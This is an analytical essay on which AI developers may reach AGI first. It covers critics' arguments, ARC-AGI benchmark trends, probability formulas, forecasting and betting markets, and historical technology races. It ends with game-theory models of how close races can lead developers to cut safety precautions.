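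### The dispute over language models

In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. The best argument for his view is that the same basic method has repeatedly produced abilities that critics said it would never have. Reinforcement learning also removes an obvious limit of copying human text, because a model can discover solutions that no person wrote down, as long as a computer can check the answer. If something is missing, models that are good at AI research may help find it.

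Developers have a worse record on dates. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic put the figure at about 80% for its own code. Like Amodei, people who sell AI often predict a change correctly but expect it too soon.

Even developers disagree about how much work remains. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd applies a DeepMind scale on which a "competent" AGI matches the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. DeepMind's 2025 update put AI one level lower, at "emerging". Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years, and has suggested it may take one or two more breakthroughs.

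The critics agree that something is missing, but not on what it is.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to start his own company, thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world. He wants AI to learn a model of how the world works, largely from video, and plan with it. He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token after another. If each step has a 1% chance of going fatally wrong, a 1,000-step answer has almost no chance of being right. This argument would hold if models couldn't notice and correct their mistakes, but they increasingly can, and METR's time horizons could hardly have reached 16 hours otherwise. In January 2022, LeCun predicted that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year or so, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.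 He has a stronger case in robotics, where language models have achieved much less.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is an awkward critic for the developers because they often quote him. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that use more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Levin and Maas cited it as a reason to think that larger language models might be enough for AGI. But Sutton thinks language models imitate people. He believes an intelligent system must have goals and keep learning from the consequences of its actions. Reinforcement learning partly meets these requirements during training, but the model stops learning when the developer releases it.

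Ilya Sutskever helped to create the current approach as OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive in perhaps ten hours, while a model that excels at contest programming after enormous practice may still reintroduce a bug it has just fixed. Sutskever expects the current approach to keep improving and then fall short, a prediction that is difficult to test in advance. Safe Superintelligence has no public product, so outsiders can't judge his alternative either.

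Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and that reliable reasoning would need symbolic methods as well. Progress since then has been much faster than the phrase suggests. His narrower complaint, that language models make things up, has held up better. GPT-5 scored zero out of four for avoiding made-up answers on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, though Marcus co-wrote the paper. Some of the best results in mathematics came from systems that combine a language model with symbolic software that checks proofs. Marcus can cite this as support for his view, while the developers can reply that the language model is just using a tool.

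Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a different objection. According to TechSpot, he told *New Scientist* that vast investments in scaling without comparable efforts to understand the models had always seemed misplaced. He could be right even if scaling reaches AGI, since a developer may succeed without understanding why.

### What happened on the ARC tests

François Chollet cares about how efficiently a system learns, so he isn't impressed by a model that has practised millions of similar problems. In 2019 he published a test of learning efficiency, the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that changes one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) combines several rules in one puzzle, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces the grids with games that come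 without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a test of how a model handles novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

| Test | Early result | Later result | Time from the test's release to the later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 76% (o3 preview, December 2024) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 3% (o3, 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | 11 months |
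| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (best model at release) | 63% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5 months |

Astra's score is from the harness that ARC Prize uses for every developer.

In June 2024 Chollet called language models an off-ramp on the path to AGI, and said that making them larger wouldn't solve his ARC-AGI puzzles. He was right about size, since GPT-4o scored only 5% that year and even GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at its release in 2025, scored about 10%. But OpenAI's o3 had already reached 76% by reasoning at length before it answered, which it had learned to do through reinforcement learning. Chollet promptly acknowledged this as a breakthrough. He also correctly predicted that o3 would score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

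He was therefore a better forecaster than most people on either side. His predictions about particular models held, but anyone who concluded that the whole approach had reached its limit was proved wrong within months. Scores on each new test started near zero, but each test stayed hard for a much shorter time than the one before.

A critic can still object that developers knew what the tests looked like and trained for them. That probably explains part of the scores, which would mean they overstate how well models cope with real novelty. It can't explain them fully, because the final puzzles are private and ARC-AGI-3 requires something quite different from the grids. Chollet also never claimed that solving his puzzles would prove a system was AGI, only that an AGI should be able to solve them.

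The reasons a model fails may be more informative than its score. ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had AI agents compare it with the recorded reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find where the models went wrong. If a new model stops making one kind of mistake, that is better evidence about the approach than a higher total score, which could come from many small gains.

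On this record, claims that language models will never pass a particular test deserve little weight if a computer can mark the test quickly, because developers can then train models on it with reinforcement learning. The critics' objections that still stand mostly concern abilities that are slow or difficult to mark, such as learning a job over several months, admitting ignorance, or handling unfamiliar physical objects.

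### The projects of 2020 in hindsight

Fitzgerald and colleagues collected most of the data for their survey between June and September 2020, just after OpenAI had published GPT-3. They concluded that the field had changed little since 2017, which was true by their criteria. But one approach had begun to work better, and they hadn't tried to assess how well approaches worked.

Of the four largest projects, the two brain simulations have ended. The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023 after ten years and roughly €600 million in funding, mostly from the European Union. It left behind shared tools and data for neuroscientists. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, having built detailed simulations of parts of the mouse brain. The two projects produced useful science but no system with anything like general intelligence.

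DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023, and the combined group makes Gemini. The survey left out Google Brain, along with most deep-learning work, but in 2017 Google Brain's researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models. OpenAI, the fourth, used that design for GPT-3 and is still among the leaders.

The symbolic and brain-inspired projects on the list have no performance record that would justify ranking them near the frontier. Cyc, which began in 1984 to write down common sense as millions of logical statements, has not become a contender, and its founder, Douglas Lenat, died in 2023. An Alphabet robotics company bought much of Vicarious, whose vision systems drew on neuroscience, in 2022. The developers of OpenCog, which combines symbolic reasoning with other methods, are still rebuilding it under the name Hyperon. These histories don't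 prove that the projects' ideas were wrong, since they had a tiny fraction of the money that went into language models.

Four of the eight highest-scoring developers in Epoch AI's September data didn't exist in 2020. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot date from 2023. Alibaba existed but wasn't on the list, and Meta, then called Facebook, appeared only through a small project called CommAI.

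A careful judge in 2020 could have placed the brain simulations well below DeepMind and OpenAI. Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, and that deadline had passed. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management. More importantly, neither project's simulation could do anything an AGI would need to do, so nobody could measure its progress towards AGI.

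OpenAI had much better evidence. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws in January 2020, and GPT-3 then showed that a larger model could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each. GPT-3's compute cost an estimated $12 million, according to Levin and Maas, which left plenty of room to spend more. A judge with this evidence could reasonably have treated scaling as one of the most promising approaches, but should not have been confident that it would work, because GPT-3 failed every ARC puzzle and nobody had yet used reinforcement learning to make a language model reason at length.

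A judge in 2020 couldn't have named Anthropic but could have expected a company like it. Several of its founders had worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and they took that knowledge with them. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, a small group of experienced people with enough money could join the leaders within two or three years. Ranking approaches would therefore have been more useful than ranking projects, provided the judge allowed for companies that didn't exist yet.

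## Estimating who will be first, and how often such estimates have failed

To forecast who will reach AGI first, we have to combine each project's position, speed and approach into one probability. If we assume for now that every approach can work, position and speed combine easily:

time to AGI = remaining distance ÷ rate

Suppose AGI begins at 200 ECI points, an arbitrary choice. A project at 167 that gains 14 points a year will get there in 28.3 months, and a rival at 165 improving at the same rate will need 30.0 months. If AGI begins at 260 instead, the two projects will need 79.7 and 81.4 months. The first project wins by 1.7 months in both cases.

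So we can compare two equally fast projects without knowing how far away AGI is. This helps because forecasts vary widely. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Most of that uncertainty is presumably about how hard AGI is, which affects every project alike. Misjudging the speed that both projects share doesn't change their order either. If both are half as fast as estimated, the lead doubles to 3.4 months, but the same project is ahead.

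Uncertainty about a single project doesn't cancel out this way. Its score may be wrong, it may have a much better unreleased model, or an expensive training run may fail.

### The odds for two projects

Suppose that two projects are equally fast, and that our errors about their arrival dates are independent and follow bell curves. Then:

P(leader first) = Φ(L ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

L is the lead in months, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors. Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve is below x. With σ = 6 months for each project, the square root is about 8.5 months. OpenAI's 1.7-month lead over Anthropic in September then gives OpenAI a 58% chance of being first. A 12-month lead would give it a 92% chance.

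| Lead | σ = 3 months each | σ = 6 months each | σ = 12 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 66% | 58% | 54% |
| 6 months | 92% | 76% | 64% |
| 12 months | over 99% | 92% | 76% |

Six months is an illustrative value for σ, which nobody has measured. Errors in the ECI account for less than two months of it, and the rest allows for unreleased models and for events that affect only one of the two projects before AGI arrives. Because of this added uncertainty, OpenAI's odds of beating Anthropic to AGI are much closer to even than the odds that it had the better model in September, which were about three to one. A longer race leaves more time for such events, so σ should be larger if AGI is ten years away than if it is two.

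We could also use the formula to define clusters, putting two projects in the same cluster if neither has more than an 80% chance of beating the other. With σ at six months for each project, this means any lead under about seven months. On 1 September, all eight developers in Epoch AI's table passed this test when compared with the leader. This cluster is wider than the two clusters visible in the scores because it allows for future setbacks as well as measurement errors. The seven-month boundary is only approximate, since the release of GPT-6 Astra two days later left six of the developers just outside the cluster.

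The errors may be correlated. If a chip shortage would delay both projects, part of the uncertainty is shared and cancels out when the two are compared. With a correlation of 0.5, the leader's chance of finishing first rises from 58% to 61% for the short lead, and from 92% to 98% for the long one.

### Unequal speeds, different approaches and unknown rivals

The distance to AGI matters again when one project is improving faster than the other. The follower in the earlier example is five points behind and gains 18 points a year, while the leader gains 14. The follower catches up in 15 months, when both are 17.5 points above the leader's current score. The leader reaches AGI first only if AGI begins below that level, so someone who thinks there's a 30% chance that AGI is less than 17.5 points away should give the leader about a 30% chance of being first, before allowing for setbacks.

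Differences in approach can matter even more. Suppose project A relies on language models, which have a 60% chance of being able to reach AGI, and project B relies on another method with a 20% chance. Suppose also that these chances are independent and that A is a year ahead, which gives it a 92% chance of winning if both methods work.

| | A is first | B is first | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
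| B uses the other method | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| B also uses language models | 55% | 5% | 40% |

B nearly doubles its chance of winning by choosing the method that is less likely to work, because it can then win when A's method fails. This may be why some critics of language models have started companies instead of joining the leaders. But the table overstates B's chance, because A could copy B's method if it began to produce good results, and A may have far more chips to run it on.

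Having many rivals also reduces the leader's chance of being first, even if each is well behind. A project 12 months ahead of one rival has a 92% chance, but only about 76% if it is 12 months ahead of five independent rivals.

Some probability also has to go to projects that aren't on the list. If we give them 10%, OpenAI's 58% becomes 52% and Anthropic's 42% becomes 38%. Zero would be hard to justify, since four of the eight highest-scoring developers in September didn't exist at the time of the 2020 survey. Metaculus forecasters gave about a 50% chance that, before 2030, two or more new labs will be among the leaders within two years of their founding.

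In at least one contest, forecasters were right to take unlisted entrants seriously. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* listed six well-known developers and "another organization" as possible answers. The final forecast gave OpenAI a 29% chance, unlisted organisations 28% and Google 17%, and an unlisted organisation won.

### What forecasters and gamblers expect

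Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* opened in August 2025 and won't close until the end of 2075. A similarly worded question on the play-money market Manifold, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, resolves to whoever has made the most progress if nobody has built human-level AGI by 2030.

| First to AGI | Metaculus, November 2025 | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, November 2025 |
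|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | 35% | 33% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 22% | 22% | 29% |
| Anthropic | 18% | 26% | 12% |
| Anyone else | 26% | 19% | 36% |

The two crowds picked different favourites in the same month. Manifold's extra rule may explain part of this, because it depends on who is ahead at the end of 2029, which should favour the current leader. But The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two other Manifold markets, so some of the difference may reflect who happened to be trading. The Metaculus question had only 61 forecasters in November and 78 in June.

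Metaculus forecasters favoured Google even though its released models were months behind the leader's in June. In the simple formula, a project that is behind and no faster can't be the favourite, so the forecasters must have expected Google to speed up, perhaps because of its money and its own chips. That expectation began to look sensible in October, when Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 59, according to Google's announcement as reported in PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. This doesn't prove the forecast right, since the question is about AGI, but it shows that a gap of several months can close within a season.

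People bet much more money on who will top a leaderboard on a certain day. On the exchange Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of roughly 60%. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports that by 14 August 2026, traders had exchanged over $8.7 million on which company would have the best AI at the end of the year, as judged by first place on Arena. Prices implied a 66% chance for Anthropic's Claude, 14.5% for ChatGPT and 9% for Grok.

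IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that by the end of November, Google's models held the top three places in Arena's text ranking and Anthropic's best was fifth. Anthropic may still recover before the market closes on 31 December. The top model was only 20 points ahead of Anthropic's best, so voters would prefer the top model's answers about 53% of the time. Google could therefore be the market's clear winner because of a difference that most users would hardly notice.

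Which company appears to be ahead also depends on the leaderboard. In the same week, Anthropic had the top three models in Arena's ranking for web development. Its Claude Fable 5.2 also led a ranking of AI agents, as 杨 reported in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (2026).

Another Kalshi market uses the average coding score on LiveBench, a benchmark that changes its questions regularly. In late August, traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance of winning, while a panel of eight gave it 35% and OpenAI 37%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The panel gave 9.5% to companies without a contract, one of which, Abacus.AI, had the fifth-best model. If one of those companies wins, all nine contracts pay nothing, so the prices understate each listed company's chance of beating the other listed ones.

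The closing date can decide the winner too. OpenAI led Arena when Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) opened in December 2024, but Google led when it closed in November 2025. By then the crowd gave Google a 93% chance, which isn't impressive because people could see the ranking the day before. Good Judgment Open then asked the same question for 13 November 2026. In January the crowd gave Google 41%, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14% and Anthropic 13%. Google led Arena's ranking for that week, but according to 杨, Anthropic led on 27 September and Google passed it four days later, so Anthropic would have won if the question had closed at the end of September.

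MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a note from a Japanese bank, reports that Arena's rankings have changed dozens of times in three years, and that the gap between first and tenth place is often statistically insignificant. Prices on these markets can change even faster. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, traders misread a leaderboard as showing GPT-5 doing better than it had. A trader who noticed the mistake bought contracts on Google's Gemini at about 40 cents and sold them hours later at 87, according to Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025). The rise in price presumably didn't reflect a comparable rise in Google's chance of building AGI.

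Kalshi's market on whether any company will achieve AGI pays if a company officially announces that it has, under the rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*. Traders put the chance at 64% before 2029 and 73% before 2031. These prices may partly reflect how likely companies are to make such an announcement, since a press release could satisfy the rules and building AGI without announcing it would not.

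Nobody can yet check a forecast of who will be first to AGI, but we know how earlier technological races turned out, including some in which people misjudged their rivals. The four cases below are famous because the estimates were wrong, so they can show how such estimates fail but not how often.

### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had excellent physicists, uranium from occupied Czechoslovakia and, from 1940, control of the Norwegian plant that made most of the world's heavy water, which some reactors use. In May 1942, James Conant, one of the scientists directing America's atomic research, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

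The Germans had already given up on building a bomb during the war. Early that year, the German army concluded that a weapon would take too long and handed the research to a civilian council. The scientists kept trying to build a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one in December 1942.

Although the Allies knew a lot about Germany's resources, they knew very little about its results, and they assumed German officials would see the same promise in the bomb as Allied officials did. By early 1944, British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large bomb programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer evidence. He got it that November, when an American mission called Alsos found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

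Fear of a German bomb was the main reason refugee scientists had urged the United States to start work. It also led the Allies to sabotage and then bomb the heavy-water plant. The Manhattan Project continued after the fear turned out to be groundless. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 because he saw no further justification for the work, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August.

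### The first Soviet bomb

After the war, American officials made the opposite mistake. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good uranium. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviets could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and that mid-1953 was the most probable date.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion. On 20 September, while scientists were still confirming the dust's origin, the CIA repeated in a memorandum that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days after that.

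The analysts based their dates largely on how much uranium they thought the Soviet Union could obtain. They had too little information about its mines, and they didn't know how much it had learned from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Like a developer that distils a rival's model, the Soviet Union could skip some of the work the United States had done.

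In September 1944, Conant and Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, had correctly warned that another capable country could match the American position in three or four years. They reasoned that the basic science was no secret and that other countries had good physicists too. This general argument produced a more accurate forecast than the CIA's detailed estimate, because the CIA had the details wrong.

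Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the United States expanded its production of atomic weapons.

The CIA's most probable date was almost four years too late, which makes a σ of six months look very optimistic for a secretive rival. If we keep six months for a leader we know well but use 24 months for its rival, a 12-month lead gives the leader only a 69% chance of being first, instead of 92%. Knowing one's own project well doesn't help much if the estimate of the rival's arrival date could be off by years.

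### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians warned of a *missile gap*, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

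The missile gap favored the United States. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower.

Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet engineers could build a long-range missile. American analysts then mistakenly inferred how many they would build from what Soviet factories could produce. The missile was huge, slow to prepare and expensive to base, so the Soviet leadership deployed only a few and waited for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev nonetheless boasted about mass production. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts couldn't rule out launch sites elsewhere. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, argued for the higher estimates.

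Photographs from the first spy satellites, which began to arrive in August 1960, largely settled the question of Soviet missile strength. But the earlier, mistaken estimate had already encouraged Kennedy to speed up the American missile programme, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Satellites can photograph data centers as well as missile sites, but they can't show what the models inside a data center can do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that any government-run AGI project have a specialised division to track its adversaries' progress. Its analysts would struggle, as analysts did in 1958, to distinguish what a rival could do from what it had done.

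### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had said that training the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, and people soon connected that figure with R1 itself. Many concluded that a small Chinese company had caught up with the best American developers for almost nothing, and that developers would need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

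R1 was good, and closer to the best released model than many Americans had thought a Chinese developer could get. But it was still one to four months behind, and most of the record-setting Chinese models that followed were further behind.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was a poor guide to what a competitor would have to spend. It covered only the rented computing time for the final training run. DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Yet commentators often compared it with the entire budgets of American companies.

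Investors changed their minds fairly quickly, and Nvidia's shares were at a record high by that summer. In Washington, R1 strengthened calls for tighter controls on chip exports. In April the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to let them resume. It is hard to say how much R1 influenced either decision.

Sam Altman praised the model, welcomed the competition and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI had already demonstrated o3, the successor to o1, in December. So OpenAI was promising to speed up because of a rival that was further behind than it appeared from the public models.

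## How similar capability can lead to less safety: the formal models

OpenAI promised to speed up because a rival seemed close. A project in that position might also skip safety work, and game theorists have built models to find out when it would gain from that. Nobody can measure most of the quantities in these models, so the models can't predict the chance of a disaster. They are useful mainly for finding out which assumptions make a close race dangerous.

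### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model behind the warning that a group of similarly capable projects could race dangerously. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute first released the paper as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2016.

In the model, n projects compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a project down, so

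score = c − s

and the project with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never launch anything.

A project's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the project loses when a rival succeeds instead. A project with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for one with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

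Capability and safety share a scale, so a project that drops every precaution gains as much as it would from one more unit of capability. The largest possible capability gap between two projects is μ. If μ is 2, that gap is twice what a project can gain by dropping every precaution, and ability matters more than recklessness. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest project can overtake the strongest by taking enough risks.

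### Why a small lead leaves little room for safety

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next project by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s. The follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which gives the follower (1 − e)s. The follower should therefore overtake if

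s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can prevent this by keeping its own safety down to Δ/e. It has no reason to go lower, so its safety in equilibrium is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

When e is 1, the follower gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will take any gamble, even one with almost no precautions. A leader that is 0.1 ahead can stay in front of such a rival only if its own precautions set it back by no more than 0.1.

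The first row, where the two projects are equally able, is the alarming one. If both took every precaution, each would win half the time and there would be no disaster. But either could then win for certain by lowering its safety from 1 to 0.99. The other would then go to 0.98, and so on down to zero, where disaster is certain and both get nothing.

To apply this to real projects, we would need to know how much time a developer could save by dropping all its safety work. If the answer were six months, OpenAI's 1.7-month lead over Anthropic in September would be a Δ of 0.28. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would be 72%. But the six months are a guess, and the result also depends on the higher score always winning, however small the difference.

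### What happens when projects know less

Projects don't usually know exactly how far ahead they are, so Armstrong and colleagues worked out two more cases. In the first, each project knows its own capability but nobody else's. In the second, projects don't even know their own. In 2013 they thought the second case was close to the truth about AI, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would work.

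If nobody knows anything, every project chooses the same safety level s. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en)

so this is the equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1. If each project knows only its own capability, similar reasoning gives

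s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1)

which means that stronger projects are more careful. A weak project has less to lose by gambling, because it would seldom win otherwise.

The table gives the overall chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the projects might turn out to have.

| Projects | Enmity (e) | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
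| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

With two projects, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, there is no risk if the projects know nobody's capability, including their own. This is only just true, since the risk would be 10% if μ were 1.8. If μ is 2 and each project learns its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. The more capable project has an average capability of 1.33, so its average safety is 67%.

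When all the capabilities are public, average safety is only 58%, below the 67% that the average gap of 0.67 between the two projects would allow if safety had no upper limit. A quarter of the time the gap is more than 1, and the leader can't use the excess because it is already taking every precaution. These lopsided races therefore can't make up for the low safety in close ones.

Five projects are more dangerous than two in all three cases. If nobody knows any project's capability, each of the five has only a 20% chance of winning, so it seldom suffers from the extra risk it takes. If capabilities are public, the average gap between the top two shrinks from 0.67 with two projects to 0.33 with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds, using a newer model, that an industry with fixed resources puts more of them into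 speed when it is more fragmented.

The one exception is that extra competitors can make the race safer when projects know only their own capability and μ is large, because at least one project is likely to be good enough to win carefully. With an enmity of 0.5, five projects are safer than two once μ is above about 3.8.

Public knowledge isn't always worse than private knowledge either. If μ is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the risk with two projects is 83% whether capabilities are public or private. Halving the enmity lowers it to 67% when capabilities are public, but only to 78% when they are private. This is because a leader that can see a follower less determined to win needs to guard against only that follower, while a project that can't see its rivals has to allow for one almost as strong as itself.

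Raising μ from 0.5 to 2 reverses the order again. When capabilities are private, a reckless winner is likely only if every project is weak, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. A reckless winner is also likely among stronger projects if capabilities are public and the top two are close. With two projects, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 10, the risk is 1.3% when capabilities are private and 9.7% when they are public.

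### What a published ranking would change

Publishing a good assessment of AI projects brings each project closer to knowing every project's capability, not just its own. The figures above average over all possible capability gaps, but the effect of publishing depends on the actual gap, and an assessor usually has some idea of its size.

In a race between two projects with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, a leader with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 if it knows only its own capability. If an assessor then reveals that the rival's capability is 1.4, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2. If the rival's capability is 0.4, the leader can take every precaution. In this example, revealing the rival's capability makes the leader less careful whenever the rival has more than half the leader's capability.

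An assessor might therefore want to publish only when the gap is large. This wouldn't work for long, because projects would learn that silence meant a close race.

The leading developers are also far from completely ignorant. They can read the same indices as everyone else and use one another's products, so an outside ranking adds less to what they know than the model suggests. Keeping the ranking secret would leave the public and governments less informed than the developers.

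### When luck helps to decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the rule that the higher score always wins. They write about two states developing a military technology, but the mathematics is the same for companies. If project A's score is k₁ and project B's is k₂, then

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

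where m is *decisiveness*, meaning how strongly a small advantage determines who wins. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss. As m increases, luck matters less, and in the limit the better score always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Luck changes the result most when the projects are equally able. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by only mε/4, instead of jumping from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth e × s. The project would have won half the time anyway, so the cut costs it ε/2. The two are equal when

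s = 2/(me)

again up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, two equal projects take every precaution as long as m is no more than 2. The next table solves the equations for several values of m, with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities. Its second column shows what the number means, by pitting a project that takes no precautions against an equally able one that takes all of them.

| Decisiveness (m) | Reckless project's chance of beating a careful equal | Disaster if the projects are level | Disaster if the lead is 0.5 |
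|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 58% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 100% | 50% |

So a race between equal projects leads to certain disaster only if luck plays no part. How decisive the real race is depends partly on how much time a project would save by dropping all safety work. Suppose each project's arrival date is uncertain by about six months, as in the earlier forecast of who will be first. If dropping safety work would save six months, m is about 1.3, and equal projects have no reason to cut safety. If it would save two years, m is about 5, and equal projects would keep only 39% of full safety.

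The break-even point is about nine months. If safety work delays a project much less than luck could, cutting it is a poor way to win, but if it delays the project much more, a close race is dangerous. How these two delays compare matters more than the exact size of anyone's lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that luck changes the effect of information. Public knowledge leads projects to compete less if they learn they are far apart, and to cut more corners if they learn they are close. When luck matters, the second effect is weaker, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. In an example with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. An m of 6 is very high. If dropping all safety work saved six months, each project's arrival date would have to be predictable to within about five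 or six weeks.

Even above 6, the difference in that example may not be large. With no luck at all, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with historical examples. They argue that the space race was risky because it was close and public, while South Africa avoided a race by keeping its small nuclear programme secret. These examples fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them.

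Decisiveness probably rises as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942 the United States could forecast when its bombs would be ready. Decisiveness could rise in the same way for AGI once only engineering remains. A ranking that makes everyone safer today could then become dangerous in the last few months before AGI, when projects most want to see it.

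### Why a wider gap can be riskier

When m is 2, a race with a lead of 0.5 has an 8% chance of disaster, while an even race has none. All of that risk comes from the follower. It has only a 36% chance of winning, so it seldom bears the consequences of the extra risk it takes, and with an enmity of 1 it has nothing to lose if the leader wins.

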